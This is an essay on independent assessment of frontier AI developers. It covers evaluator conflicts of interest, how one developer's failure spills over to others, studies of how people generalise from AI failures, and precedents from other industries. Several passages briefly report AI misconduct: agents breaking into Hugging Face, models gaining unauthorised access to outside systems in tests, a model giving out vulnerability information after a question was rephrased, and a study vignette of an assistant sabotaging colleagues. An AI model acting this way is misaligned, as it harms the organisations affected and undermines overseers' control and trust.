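An evaluator that hopes to be hired again can lose money by writing a harsh report. Suppose it earns $500,000 a year from one developer and believes that a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Writing the report would then cost it an expected $150,000 in the next year alone. An honest evaluator may write it anyway, but over time, developers that can choose their evaluators will tend to keep the ones they find comfortable. Lenient evaluators will therefore tend to get more work, even if no one has acted corruptly.

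Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. In September it nevertheless agreed to pay Accenture to embed evaluators who would attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better but that neither existed yet. She adds that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

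Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A company that has built much of its work around a product has a conflict of interest in assessing it, because it benefits from finding the product safe. But Accenture also has more reason than most to want hidden faults found, since they could hurt its own business, and it is big enough to survive losing one client. The arrangement therefore has some value, but a reader would need to know about all of these interests to judge an Accenture report. Stanciuc also found no standards for what embedded evaluators must be allowed to see or must report.

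Refusing payment removes only part of an assessor's dependence on the developer. METR took no fee for its autumn assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. Permission to carry out the assessment was a larger favour, because METR exists to study the most capable AI systems, and losing access to them could be worse for it than losing a fee.

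Even a government institute needs a developer's agreement to assess its models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI. British officials and experts could hardly have missed that this came about five weeks after the institute published its report on Mythos 5. Nothing public shows that the report led to the refusal, and the institute was testing Anthropic's models again by November. Still, an assessor in this position has to wonder whether its next critical report might lead the developer to refuse access.

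In his September pledge, Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside staff. But a bank supervisor answers to the state, and the bank cannot end the arrangement over findings it dislikes. As Gyges points out, METR has no such protection at Anthropic.

September's White House accord calls for outside assessors but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Under the accord as written, a company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, give it a narrow set of questions and report that independent assessors had examined the safeguards.

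## How can one developer's failure harm the others?

A serious failure at one AI developer could drive customers away from the others, lead to new rules for all of them, make their capital and insurance more expensive, or directly damage their systems. If the developers most likely to fail are also the ones that avoid outside assessment, the rest of the industry has a reason to get them assessed.

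Brundage and colleagues argue that when only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public stays exposed to "the industry's weakest links". They also argue that a high-profile accident, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company said a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. Companies selling shares have good reason to list every possible risk, and Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages. The warning is therefore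 better evidence that such damage is possible than that it is likely.

### How the harm can spread

The most familiar harm is to reputation. People who can't tell developers apart may trust all of them less after one fails. This should hurt developers most when their customers can easily do without AI for a while, such as a hospital that is still deciding whether to buy it.

One developer's failure can also lead to new rules for the others, because legislators seldom write a law for one company. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that two bipartisan bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, reached Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal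 officials intervene in an emergency. Its sponsors cited the incident. Two days is very little time to draft a law, so the incident probably affected the bills' timing and prospects more than their content.

Such rules do little harm to a company that already does what they require, and good rules might prevent the next incident. Still, few companies want to be the one whose failure prompts them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares companies that run AI agents to industrial plant operators and writes that "Nobody in this industry wants to be the plant that forces the regulation."

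Investors and insurers can also pass one developer's risk on to the others. If they can't tell which companies are safe, they will charge all of them for roughly the average risk, or avoid them all. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether, so even careful developers can't get coverage for those harms from them.

Finally, one developer's failure can damage others directly. A thief could use a stolen model to attack another developer, and agents can cause similar harm without being stolen, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Developers have some protection against these attacks because a well-defended network can keep out either kind of intruder, but however careful they are, they can't prevent a scandal at another company.

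### Does the least careful developer decide how safe the industry is?

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished shared goods that depend on the total of everyone's contributions from those that depend only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a city under attack. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total work of its builders, but if the wall's height varies, its lowest point matters most. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

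These rules lead to different amounts of free riding. When the total contribution matters, each party can leave the work to others. In Varian's simplest model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. When the smallest contribution matters, no party can rely on the others' extra effort to make up for its own neglect. Each party matches the others, up to the level it would have chosen for itself, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the limit.

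Hirshleifer therefore concluded that, compared with the ordinary total rule, people underprovide a shared good less under the weakest-link rule and more when only the best contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported them.

"Weak link" and "free rider" describe different problems. If AI safety depended entirely on the least careful developer, developers would have less reason than usual to free ride. The problem would be a developer that cared little about safety or found it expensive, because the others would gain nothing by being more careful than that developer. Varian also shows that when costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, since a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member. On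 this view, every new company at the frontier adds some risk, even if most newcomers are careful.

Competition makes cooperation harder still. GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the research, points out that people cooperate more easily when their own interests match the group's. In a race, these interests can conflict if each developer wants to move fast while all of them would be better off if everyone took more care.

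The table lists the closest-fitting rule for each channel through which AI developers can harm one another, because no single rule fits them all. It also includes safety research for comparison.

| What developers share | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Total, with more weight on prominent developers | Each incident can add to distrust |
| Freedom from new rules | Weakest link, roughly | One shocking incident may be enough |
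| Cheap capital and insurance | Total | Investors and insurers who can't tell developers apart charge for the average risk |
| Protection from stolen models | Weakest link, among developers with models worth stealing | A thief needs only one copy |
| Protection from runaway agents | Total | Each developer's agents are a separate source of attacks |
| Published safety research | Best shot | One good method can help everyone |

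Theft fits the weakest-link rule best, but even there the least secure company is not always the one that matters. A model a year behind the frontier is worth less to a thief than the latest one, and a company that has published its weights has nothing left to steal. The thief's motivation matters too. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has more to gain relative to its costs, but the defender has to spend all it can if the attacker does. A government that badly wanted a leading model could well be that kind of attacker.

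### How a bad reputation can outlast its cause

Collective reputation is the standing that firms share because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how it forms and why it can be hard to repair, using corruption as the main example. In the model, each member of a group repeatedly meets a new partner, who either trusts the member with a valuable task or offers a less valuable one in which cheating does less damage. Some members never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat if they benefit from it.

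The partner may discover that a member has cheated before. If the partner finds nothing, the member may be honest or may have escaped detection, so the partner also considers how the whole group has behaved. Either honesty or corruption can then sustain itself. When most members are honest, a clean record earns trust, which gives opportunists a reason to keep theirs clean. When most are corrupt, partners distrust even members with clean records, so opportunists gain nothing from honesty, and their cheating justifies the distrust.

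Suppose there are ten AI developers, eight careful and two careless, and outsiders catch one of the careless ones. Of the nine that still look careful, eight, or 89%, are. If customers need that share to be at least 80%, they will trust all nine. Now suppose four of the careful developers cut corners to release a model sooner, and outsiders again catch half of the careless ones, this time three of six. Seven developers still look careful, but only four of them, or 57%, are. Customers stop trusting all seven, including the four that did nothing wrong.

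Tirole then considers a single period in which the gains from cheating are so large that every opportunist cheats. Those who cheated have already damaged their records, so they have less to lose by continuing. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but partners can't distinguish them from old offenders who were never caught. If newcomers expect the suspicion to last long enough, they also do better by cheating, and the next newcomers face the same choice. One bad period can therefore leave the group corrupt permanently. A short crackdown fails because trust returns only after a long run of honest behaviour.

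Tirole offers this permanent damage as an example, not a general law, and his model differs from frontier AI in important ways. The group in the model has many members, and their partners don't know how old each one is, while the leading AI developers are few and well known. The damage in the model also begins with widespread misbehaviour, so the model doesn't show that one company's failure would ruin the rest.

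The model fits AI better where outsiders can see little, such as how a company protects its weights or what it does with unreleased models. A customer who knows nothing about a company's practices has to judge it by the industry's general record. Credible assessment would let the customer judge the company on its own conduct, so it is most valuable to careful developers in an industry with a bad reputation.

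### An example with five developers

Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, a fifth has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance that nobody has an incident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 86.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 13.5%. Suppose also that a year with any incident does 100 units of harm to every developer, whoever was at fault.

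| Change | Chance of at least one incident | Gain to each developer | Gain to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 0 | 0 |
| One careful developer halves its risk | 13.1% | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| All four careful developers halve their risk | 11.8% | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| The fifth developer halves its risk | 8.7% | 4.8 | 24 |

Halving the fifth developer's risk does more than twice as much good as halving the risk at all four others. Suppose this requires an assessment that costs 6. The fifth developer would gain only 4.8, so it refuses, even though the industry as a whole would gain 24. That figure doesn't include the public's losses from an incident.

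*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says this kind of free riding undermines collective investment in safety. Together, the four careful developers would gain 19.2, so they could easily afford the fee. But they would still have to agree on how to split it, and the fifth developer would have to let the assessor in.

In the same example, an assessment that costs 6 and halves the risk at one careful developer is worth only 2.2 to the industry. If the companies that volunteer for assessment are already the safest, assessors are working where they can remove the least risk.

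The example follows the total rule more closely than the weakest-link rule, even though the fifth developer is the obvious weak link, because precautions at the other four still help. The fifth matters most because it accounts for most of the risk. Its share of the risk also explains why it is so tempted to free ride, since four-fifths of the benefit of its precautions goes to the others.

Insurance can produce the same result. If each incident leads to a claim of 100 and the insurer can't tell the five developers apart, it has to charge each of them at least 2.8. A careful developer then pays almost three times the cost of its own risk, while the fifth pays just over a quarter of the cost of its risk. If the fifth halved its risk, it would save the insurer 5 a year, but its own premium would fall by only 1.

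Varian shows that a fine equal to the harm to everyone else can correct free riding under the total rule. In the example, the fine would be 400 per incident. The fifth developer would save another 20 a year in expected fines by halving its risk, so it would accept the assessment.

The weakest-link rule requires care from every firm, and Varian finds that courts would have to set a standard of care and hold liable only the firms that fall below it. Making the firm at fault pay for all the harm is generally not enough, because a firm that expects full compensation has little reason to take care. AI does not yet have a settled standard of care.

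### What changes when the assumptions change?

The example assumes that an assessment halves the fifth developer's risk. In practice, assessors may miss the main fault, or the company may not fix it. If the assessment had a one in four chance of halving the risk, the expected benefit to the industry would fall from 24 to 6, just enough to cover the cost.

A widely used developer may also matter more than a careless small one. Suppose an incident at one of the careful developers would cause everyone a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, because its models run in hospitals, banks and government offices. With a 1% chance of an incident, its expected loss would be about the same as the fifth developer's, and assessing either would be about equally worthwhile. The Hugging Face break-in shows the risk of looking only at the outsiders, since OpenAI accepts far more assessment than most of its rivals.

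The assumption that developers' risks are independent is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods and may share suppliers. If other developers had used the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, the same mistake could have caused incidents at all of them. If a shared fault added a separate 5% chance of an incident each year, the total chance would rise to 17.9%, and halving the fifth developer's own risk would still lower it by 4.6 percentage points. But the 5% would remain even if all five developers eliminated their own risks.

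Developers also have unequal stakes in the industry's reputation. A company with nothing to sell, like Safe Superintelligence, might lose only 10 in a backlash in which its rivals each lost 100. An assessment that halved a 10% risk of that backlash would be worth about 0.5 to the company, so it would refuse one that cost even 1. The developer with the least to lose could therefore be the hardest to persuade, however dangerous its work is.

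Most companies, though, would lose more from their own incident than from a rival's. If the fifth developer bore an extra loss of 24 on top of the shared 100, halving its risk would be worth 6 to it, just covering the cost of the assessment. So when assessment is cheap, a fairly small extra loss is enough to make it worthwhile. If delay and the exposure of secrets raised the cost to 20, the extra loss would have to be about 300.

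Amazon researchers reportedly found that Anthropic's Fable model would reveal information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question, and took the finding to the White House. An export control followed (Fortune, 2026). Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so a setback for Anthropic could hurt it as an investor and help it as a competitor.

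Free riding is less of a problem when rivals gain customers from a developer's failure. Suppose that after an incident at the fifth developer, each of the other four takes customers worth 60 from it. The fifth now loses an extra 240, so halving its risk is worth 16.8 to it, more than the 6 it pays for the assessment. Each rival's benefit from the fifth's precautions falls from 4.8 to 1.8. If each rival stood to win more than about 96, it would profit overall from the fifth's failures and have no commercial reason to want them prevented.

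Competition disciplines the fifth developer in this way only if its customers blame it and move to a rival. If they blame AI in general and buy less of it from everyone, the fifth developer is again better off refusing the assessment.

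## Do people blame all AI for the failure of one system?

To some extent they do. In experiments, people who read about one AI system's failure expected other systems to fail too, or thought worse of AI in general. They usually generalised less from one person's failure to other people. But the stories didn't name the systems' developers, and participants didn't have to choose between different companies' products.

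### Failures in public services

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) provide the largest body of evidence in *Algorithmic Transference*. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that support their theory.

In one study, 205 people read a news story based on a real case in Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week until the state recalculated her needs and cut this to 32. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), that another algorithm or person working for Kentucky would also get benefits wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

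That gap is modest, at 0.36 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two stories had the same effect. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of almost the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 and among 202 people with a background in technology.

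Their explanation is that people see AI as an outgroup, a group they don't belong to, and tend to think its members are all alike. In another study, 502 participants rated how similar either the algorithms or the people doing this kind of work were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46. Statistically, this difference in perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting failure, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

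A study that varied how similar the algorithms seemed is more convincing. Some of its 403 participants read that different contractors trained each state's algorithms, which therefore "share very few similarities". They rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who did not read this. Their rating was also no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person. The wording was close to an instruction not to generalise, so a subtler message might have less effect.

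Human supervision also removed the effect. When a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help, the rating was 4.30 instead of 5.39. People who felt uncomfortable with new technology generalised more from algorithms. Those who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who did badly.

The main weakness of these studies is that no group read about a system that worked, so they show how people judged algorithms and humans after a failure but not how much the failure changed those judgments. Some participants may have already expected algorithms to make mistakes about benefits. That is unlikely to fully explain their judgments, because telling them that algorithms differ from one another would then have had little effect.

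Three of the studies asked whether participants would apply for a benefit or service if they needed it. In the one with a representative sample, reluctance averaged 3.15 out of 7 among people who read about an algorithm's failure and 2.63 among those who read about a person's, so on average both groups still leaned towards applying. The belief that the second algorithm would fail accounted for only about a quarter of the extra reluctance. Most of the effect may therefore come from a dislike of letting an algorithm decide, which people could have felt without reading about any failure.

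### The assistant that sabotaged its colleagues

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing comparison between an AI and a human. Participants read about an assistant at work, which was either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for its late work. This disrupted the whole department, and many colleagues were scolded. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure.

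Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its group were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law. The 720 people in the first experiment were asked about an unnamed assistant and about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. The 684 people in the second were asked about an assistant named Ezal and about all AIs and all humans.

| Who participants rated | After sabotage | After ordinary work | Difference |
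|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the chatbot | 4.53 | 2.63 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 3.93 | 2.74 | 1.19 |
| Experiment 1: the human assistant | 5.30 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 3.49 | 2.67 | 0.82 |
| Experiment 2: Ezal, an AI | 5.17 | 2.38 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 3.61 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Experiment 2: Ezal, a human | 5.58 | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.15 | 4.05 | 0.10 |

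In the first experiment, people generalised from both kinds of assistant, and the difference between 1.19 and 0.82 was not statistically significant. In the second, they generalised only from the AI. The effect on AIs in general was about two-fifths of the effect on Ezal, so participants blamed the system at fault much more than they blamed AIs in general.

The "double standard" of the title is a little misleading, because participants who read about the sabotage still thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. But one bad example changed their view of AIs more than their view of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience of AI to hold stable views about its morals, whereas they already know of so many dishonest humans that one more doesn't change their view.

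The experiments can't show why the effect disappeared for humans, because the second one changed three things at once. It gave the assistant a name, widened the group, and asked everyone about both AIs and humans.

### Later experiments

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues ran four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalised more from AI errors than from human ones. They attribute this to a different cause, the belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) had already found, in seven preregistered studies, that this belief puts consumers off algorithmic advice. If it also causes the spillover, then after a rival's accident a careful developer might protect itself better by showing what it has changed than by stressing how different its systems are.

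*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones, according to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task expected it to be only 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. If opinions carry over this weakly between uses of the same system, they probably carry over even less between different companies' systems, although the experiment did not test reactions to a disaster. Participants also revised their beliefs at about half the rate the evidence justified, so a bad opinion of AI might fade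 slowly.

When a person is visibly involved in a failure, that person may take the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's failure while working with AI lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. This fits Longoni and colleagues' result on human supervision. This pattern offers little protection to companies whose agents act alone, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

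Wording also has some effect. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, trust after an error averaged 67.07 when the researchers called the system "AI" and 62.65 when they called it an "algorithm". Longoni and colleagues' stories mostly used "algorithm", so their results may slightly overstate how strongly people would react to a product sold as AI.

### Would a certificate protect the other developers?

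Outside assessment can protect a careful developer's reputation only if people pay attention to it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that they do. In the study, 520 people were asked to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser and no further information about it. For a second group, a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser, and for a third, a mathematical proof showed that it would respect their preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

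These assurances had almost no effect on trust, but whether the investment then succeeded or failed affected it substantially. Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which certification labels for AI had no effect. Seals on shopping websites have been more effective. In surveys, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser, so people may value certificates more in principle than when they see one.

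In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a responsible authority and personal experience seemed to increase trust in AI the most. A certificate from an unfamiliar assessor may therefore do little to improve a developer's reputation, even if the assessment is thorough.

Tausch and colleagues tested whether a certificate helps the system that carries it. A more relevant test for AI developers would be whether a certificate protects one company's system after another company's fails, but none of these studies tested that. Longoni and colleagues' study of dissimilar algorithms suggests that a certificate might help if it explained how the certified company differs from the one at fault. A seal without that explanation probably wouldn't help, especially if the company at fault had one too.

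### Does familiarity weaken the effect?

Familiarity with particular products should weaken the effect, because someone who uses several chatbots every week knows that they differ. The technology workers generalised as much as everyone else, which seems to contradict this, but they were judging a state's algorithm that they had probably never used. Longoni and colleagues also acknowledge that their test did not measure everyday knowledge of AI products.

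People also seem to judge algorithms less harshly when algorithms are the normal way to do a job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler studied this with 1,199 people in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025). Participants learned before each error whether humans or algorithms had traditionally done the task, as The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (2025) explains. They were harsher on algorithms when humans were the norm, and presenting algorithms as the norm offset that bias. The study covered only reactions to the system that made the error, but a milder reaction to that system should leave less blame to spread to others like it.

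Knowing about a type of failure may matter as much as knowing the product. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked chatbot users how hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) had affected their trust. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some in the last group learned of the problem only from an example in the survey. One of them wrote, "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

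So another court case invented by an AI system would probably do little harm to other developers, but a kind of accident that people had never imagined could do a lot. Everyday use reveals little about a company's precautions against rare disasters, so familiarity would probably protect careful developers least after the most serious accidents.

### From unnamed algorithms to named developers

Longoni and colleagues came closest to testing companies when they had 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated the chance of the same failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The lower rating for brands may not apply to AI developers, because participants assumed that people had caused the brand's errors. An accident at an AI company would involve both a brand and an AI system,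 and the study didn't test which would affect people's judgment more.

People can tell makers of a new technology apart. In a study of 288 Americans described in The Conversation, the Tesla brand reduced the perceived risk of driverless cars four times as much as the Ford brand did. The study did not test how a Tesla crash would affect Ford's reputation.

Longoni and colleagues studied public services partly because citizens usually can't choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their case. A business can choose, and if it has lost some faith in AI, it may still prefer switching to the developer it trusts most over doing without AI. It can also spend weeks testing a product, whereas many of the participants were paid 35 cents to read a short story and answer immediately. No one checked whether the participants felt the same a month later.

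Voters are in much the same position as the participants. They read a short news report about a system they have never used, and they can support or oppose rules only for AI as a whole, not for individual developers. A rival's accident might therefore bring new rules for a careful developer even if that developer keeps most of its customers.

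## What happened to innocent firms after accidents in other industries?

Firms that had no part in an accident have often lost sales or share value because of it. Toy makers with no recalls of their own sold about a quarter less than usual after other companies' recalls in 2007, and Chinese dairy exporters with clean products suffered badly from the milk scandal of 2008. But air passengers have hardly reacted to crashes, and in some industries firms gain when a rival gets into trouble. Chemical companies that had disclosed more about their environmental record lost less than others after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. However, dairy exporters that had passed a government inspection did no better than uninspected ones.

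### How researchers measure the damage

Many of these studies rely on share prices, which react to news long before anyone can count lost sales. An event study compares a share's return around an event with the return investors could have expected without it. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) describe the method in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. The researcher estimates how the firm's shares usually move with the market, using a period before the event, and from this calculates an expected return for each day around the event. The actual return minus the expected one is the abnormal return, and the sum over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

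Suppose a company's shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. On the day of a rival's accident, the market falls by 1% and the shares fall by 4.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of that drop, and the remaining -3% is the abnormal return. If the market is flat the next day and the shares recover by 0.5%, the cumulative abnormal return over the two days is -2.5%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $250 million.

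An event study of rivals measures only the net effect of an accident on their share prices. If investors expected weaker demand across the industry to lower a rival's value by 5%, and customers leaving the firm at fault to raise it by 2%, the rival's shares would fall by 3%. If they expected both effects to be 5%, the study would find no change, even though each effect was large.

Ordinary price movements can also hide a small effect. If abnormal returns typically vary by about 2% a day, a 1% loss after one accident could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 separate accidents would cut that variation to 0.2%. A single disaster may affect 50 rivals, but their share prices all move on the same day and respond to much of the same news, so they provide far less evidence than 50 separate accidents would. Studies of one disaster, such as Three Mile Island or Bhopal, have this weakness.

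Unrelated news can also distort the measurement. When the toy company Mattel announced a recall on 2 August 2007, its competitors' shares fell significantly. But one of those competitors, RC2, had reported disappointing earnings the same day, so Freedman and colleagues could not attribute the whole fall to the recall.

### When a rival goes bankrupt

The terms contagion effect and competitive effect come from research on bankruptcies. A bankruptcy can reveal trouble that a whole industry shares, such as falling demand (contagion), or trouble at one firm that its rivals can exploit (competition). Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that competitors lost 1% of their value on average, so contagion was the stronger effect overall. The loss was larger in industries with heavy debts and in those where firms' shares usually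 move together.

However, rivals can gain in concentrated industries, where a few firms hold most of the market. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that companies paid significantly higher interest margins on loans they arranged in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, but that the increase was smaller in concentrated industries.

In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found that airlines' shares rose significantly when another airline went bankrupt, while railroads' shares fell when another railroad did. They attribute this to market structure, but with only two industries, another difference could explain the result just as well. For instance, travellers can usually book with another airline if theirs stops flying, while a railroad's customers may have no other line nearby.

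Rivals probably gain less from a company's accident than from its bankruptcy. A bankrupt firm may shrink or close, and its customers then have to go elsewhere. A company that has had an accident usually stays open and can cut its prices or promise improvements to keep its customers.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania failed. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examined the daily share returns of American utilities and found significant losses, particularly among companies that had nuclear plants or planned to build them. Investors had good reason to worry, because in the following years utilities cancelled several proposed plants and the regulator tightened its safety rules.

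Most American households could not change their electricity supplier in 1979, so the other utilities' losses can't have come mainly from departing customers. Expected costs and regulation are a much more likely cause.

The size of the losses is less certain. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* warns that the method Bowen and colleagues used can give misleading results. One general difficulty is that event studies assume a share's usual relationship with the market would have continued. If a disaster makes a whole industry riskier, that relationship may change, which would make the expected returns wrong.

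Investors distinguished between utilities to some extent. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) found that companies with a lot of nuclear capacity that were already in trouble with the regulator lost more than others, as did companies with reactors close to cities. An innocent firm's losses thus depended partly on its own record and on how much harm an accident at its own plants could do.

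Earlier research found that utilities with more nuclear capacity lost more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but not after the much worse Chernobyl accident in 1986. Investors may have decided that Chernobyl revealed little new about American plants, because no American utility used its Soviet reactor design, or they may already have allowed for the danger after Three Mile Island.

In December 1984, a leak from Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people and injured 200,000. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found a significant industry-wide fall in the shares of other chemical firms. As with the utilities, investors could reasonably expect stricter rules for every firm. Such rules raise operating costs, and companies also spend money trying to influence them. Both industries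 later set up programmes to regulate themselves.

### Milk that importers stopped trusting

In September 2008 a scandal broke over Chinese dairy products that contained melamine, an industrial chemical. In *Collective Reputation in Trade*, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019) combined export records for individual firms and products with official inspection results. The export revenue of contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the trend for Chinese industry. The fall for uncontaminated firms was 64% as large.

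Some countries banned Chinese dairy products, which would have hurt innocent exporters whatever buyers thought of them. But Bai and colleagues found similar results when they left those countries out. In the remaining countries, firms that sold the types of product in which inspectors had found melamine still did worse than firms that sold other dairy products.

The spillover was smaller in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved. Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of contaminated firms, but foreign ones usually didn't, so many importers would have had difficulty telling a guilty dairy from an innocent one. New exporters suffered more than established ones, probably because they had less of a reputation. Bai and colleagues also found that supply chains affected the spillover, especially where separate companies handled different stages of production.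 A buyer there has to trust a dairy's suppliers as well as the dairy.

### Toys with lead in the paint

American regulators recalled more than 200 kinds of toys and other children's products in 2007, far more than in earlier years. Most of the toys contained too much lead, and almost all came from China. About 78% of the recalled toys were no longer on active sale, and shops removed the rest, so any later fall in sales reflects what parents concluded about other toys.

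Freedman and colleagues found, using sales data for infant and preschool toys, that manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier. A weak economy is an unlikely cause, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by 43%. But toys go in and out of fashion quickly, so comparing one Christmas with another gives only a rough estimate of the recalls' effect.

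Parents treated some toys differently from others. The Thomas recalls in the table involved wooden trains and accessories made by RC2, and the Dora recall involved figures made by Mattel. Other companies also make toys of both characters under licence.

| Toys | Change in adjusted Christmas sales, 2007 |
|---|---|
| RC2's Thomas vehicles | -58.5% |
| Other makers' Thomas vehicles | -42.9% |
| Other makers' toys that were neither Thomas toys nor vehicles | -21% |
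| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets | -53% |
| Other makers' Dora toys of different kinds | More than +40% |

Other companies' Thomas trains look much like RC2's, and they lost twice as much as unrelated toys. The makers of other Dora products gained. Those products included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which few people would confuse with a painted figure. Contagion and competitive effects could therefore occur in the same industry and season, depending on how similar the products were. Freedman and colleagues cite earlier research on car recalls, which similarly found that demand fell for the recalled model and for cars of a similar size from other manufacturers, but not for the same manufacturer's other cars.

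The companies at fault could also offset some of their losses with sales of other toys. Manufacturers with recalls sold more in their unaffected categories than manufacturers without recalls did. Large firms may have promoted their other toys, or parents may not have known which company made which toy. A small company that made only one type of toy could not offset its losses this way, even if it had a perfect record.

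Recalls that received fewer than ten news stories had no detectable effect on sales, while those that received more than 100 were followed by large falls. All the recalls with more than 100 stories were Mattel's, though, so the effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of Mattel's name.

In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. But the share of infant and preschool toys made elsewhere did not rise that Christmas, and was near the bottom of its usual range of 2.5% to 4.9%. Almost every manufacturer produced in China, so people who wanted to avoid Chinese toys had little else to buy.

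An event study can miss a slow spillover. Average returns around the 2007 recall announcements were 0.09% below expectations over two days and 0.37% below over three, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet between late May and the end of the year, the shares of toy makers with recalls fell by 25.6% and those of toy makers without recalls fell by 7.6%, while the wider market continued on its previous trend. Investors seem to have realised gradually that the industry had a problem. They may have expected lower sales or the costs of new regulation. In 2008 Congress passed a stricter product safety law, which also applied to manufacturers that had never had a recall.

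### Air crashes

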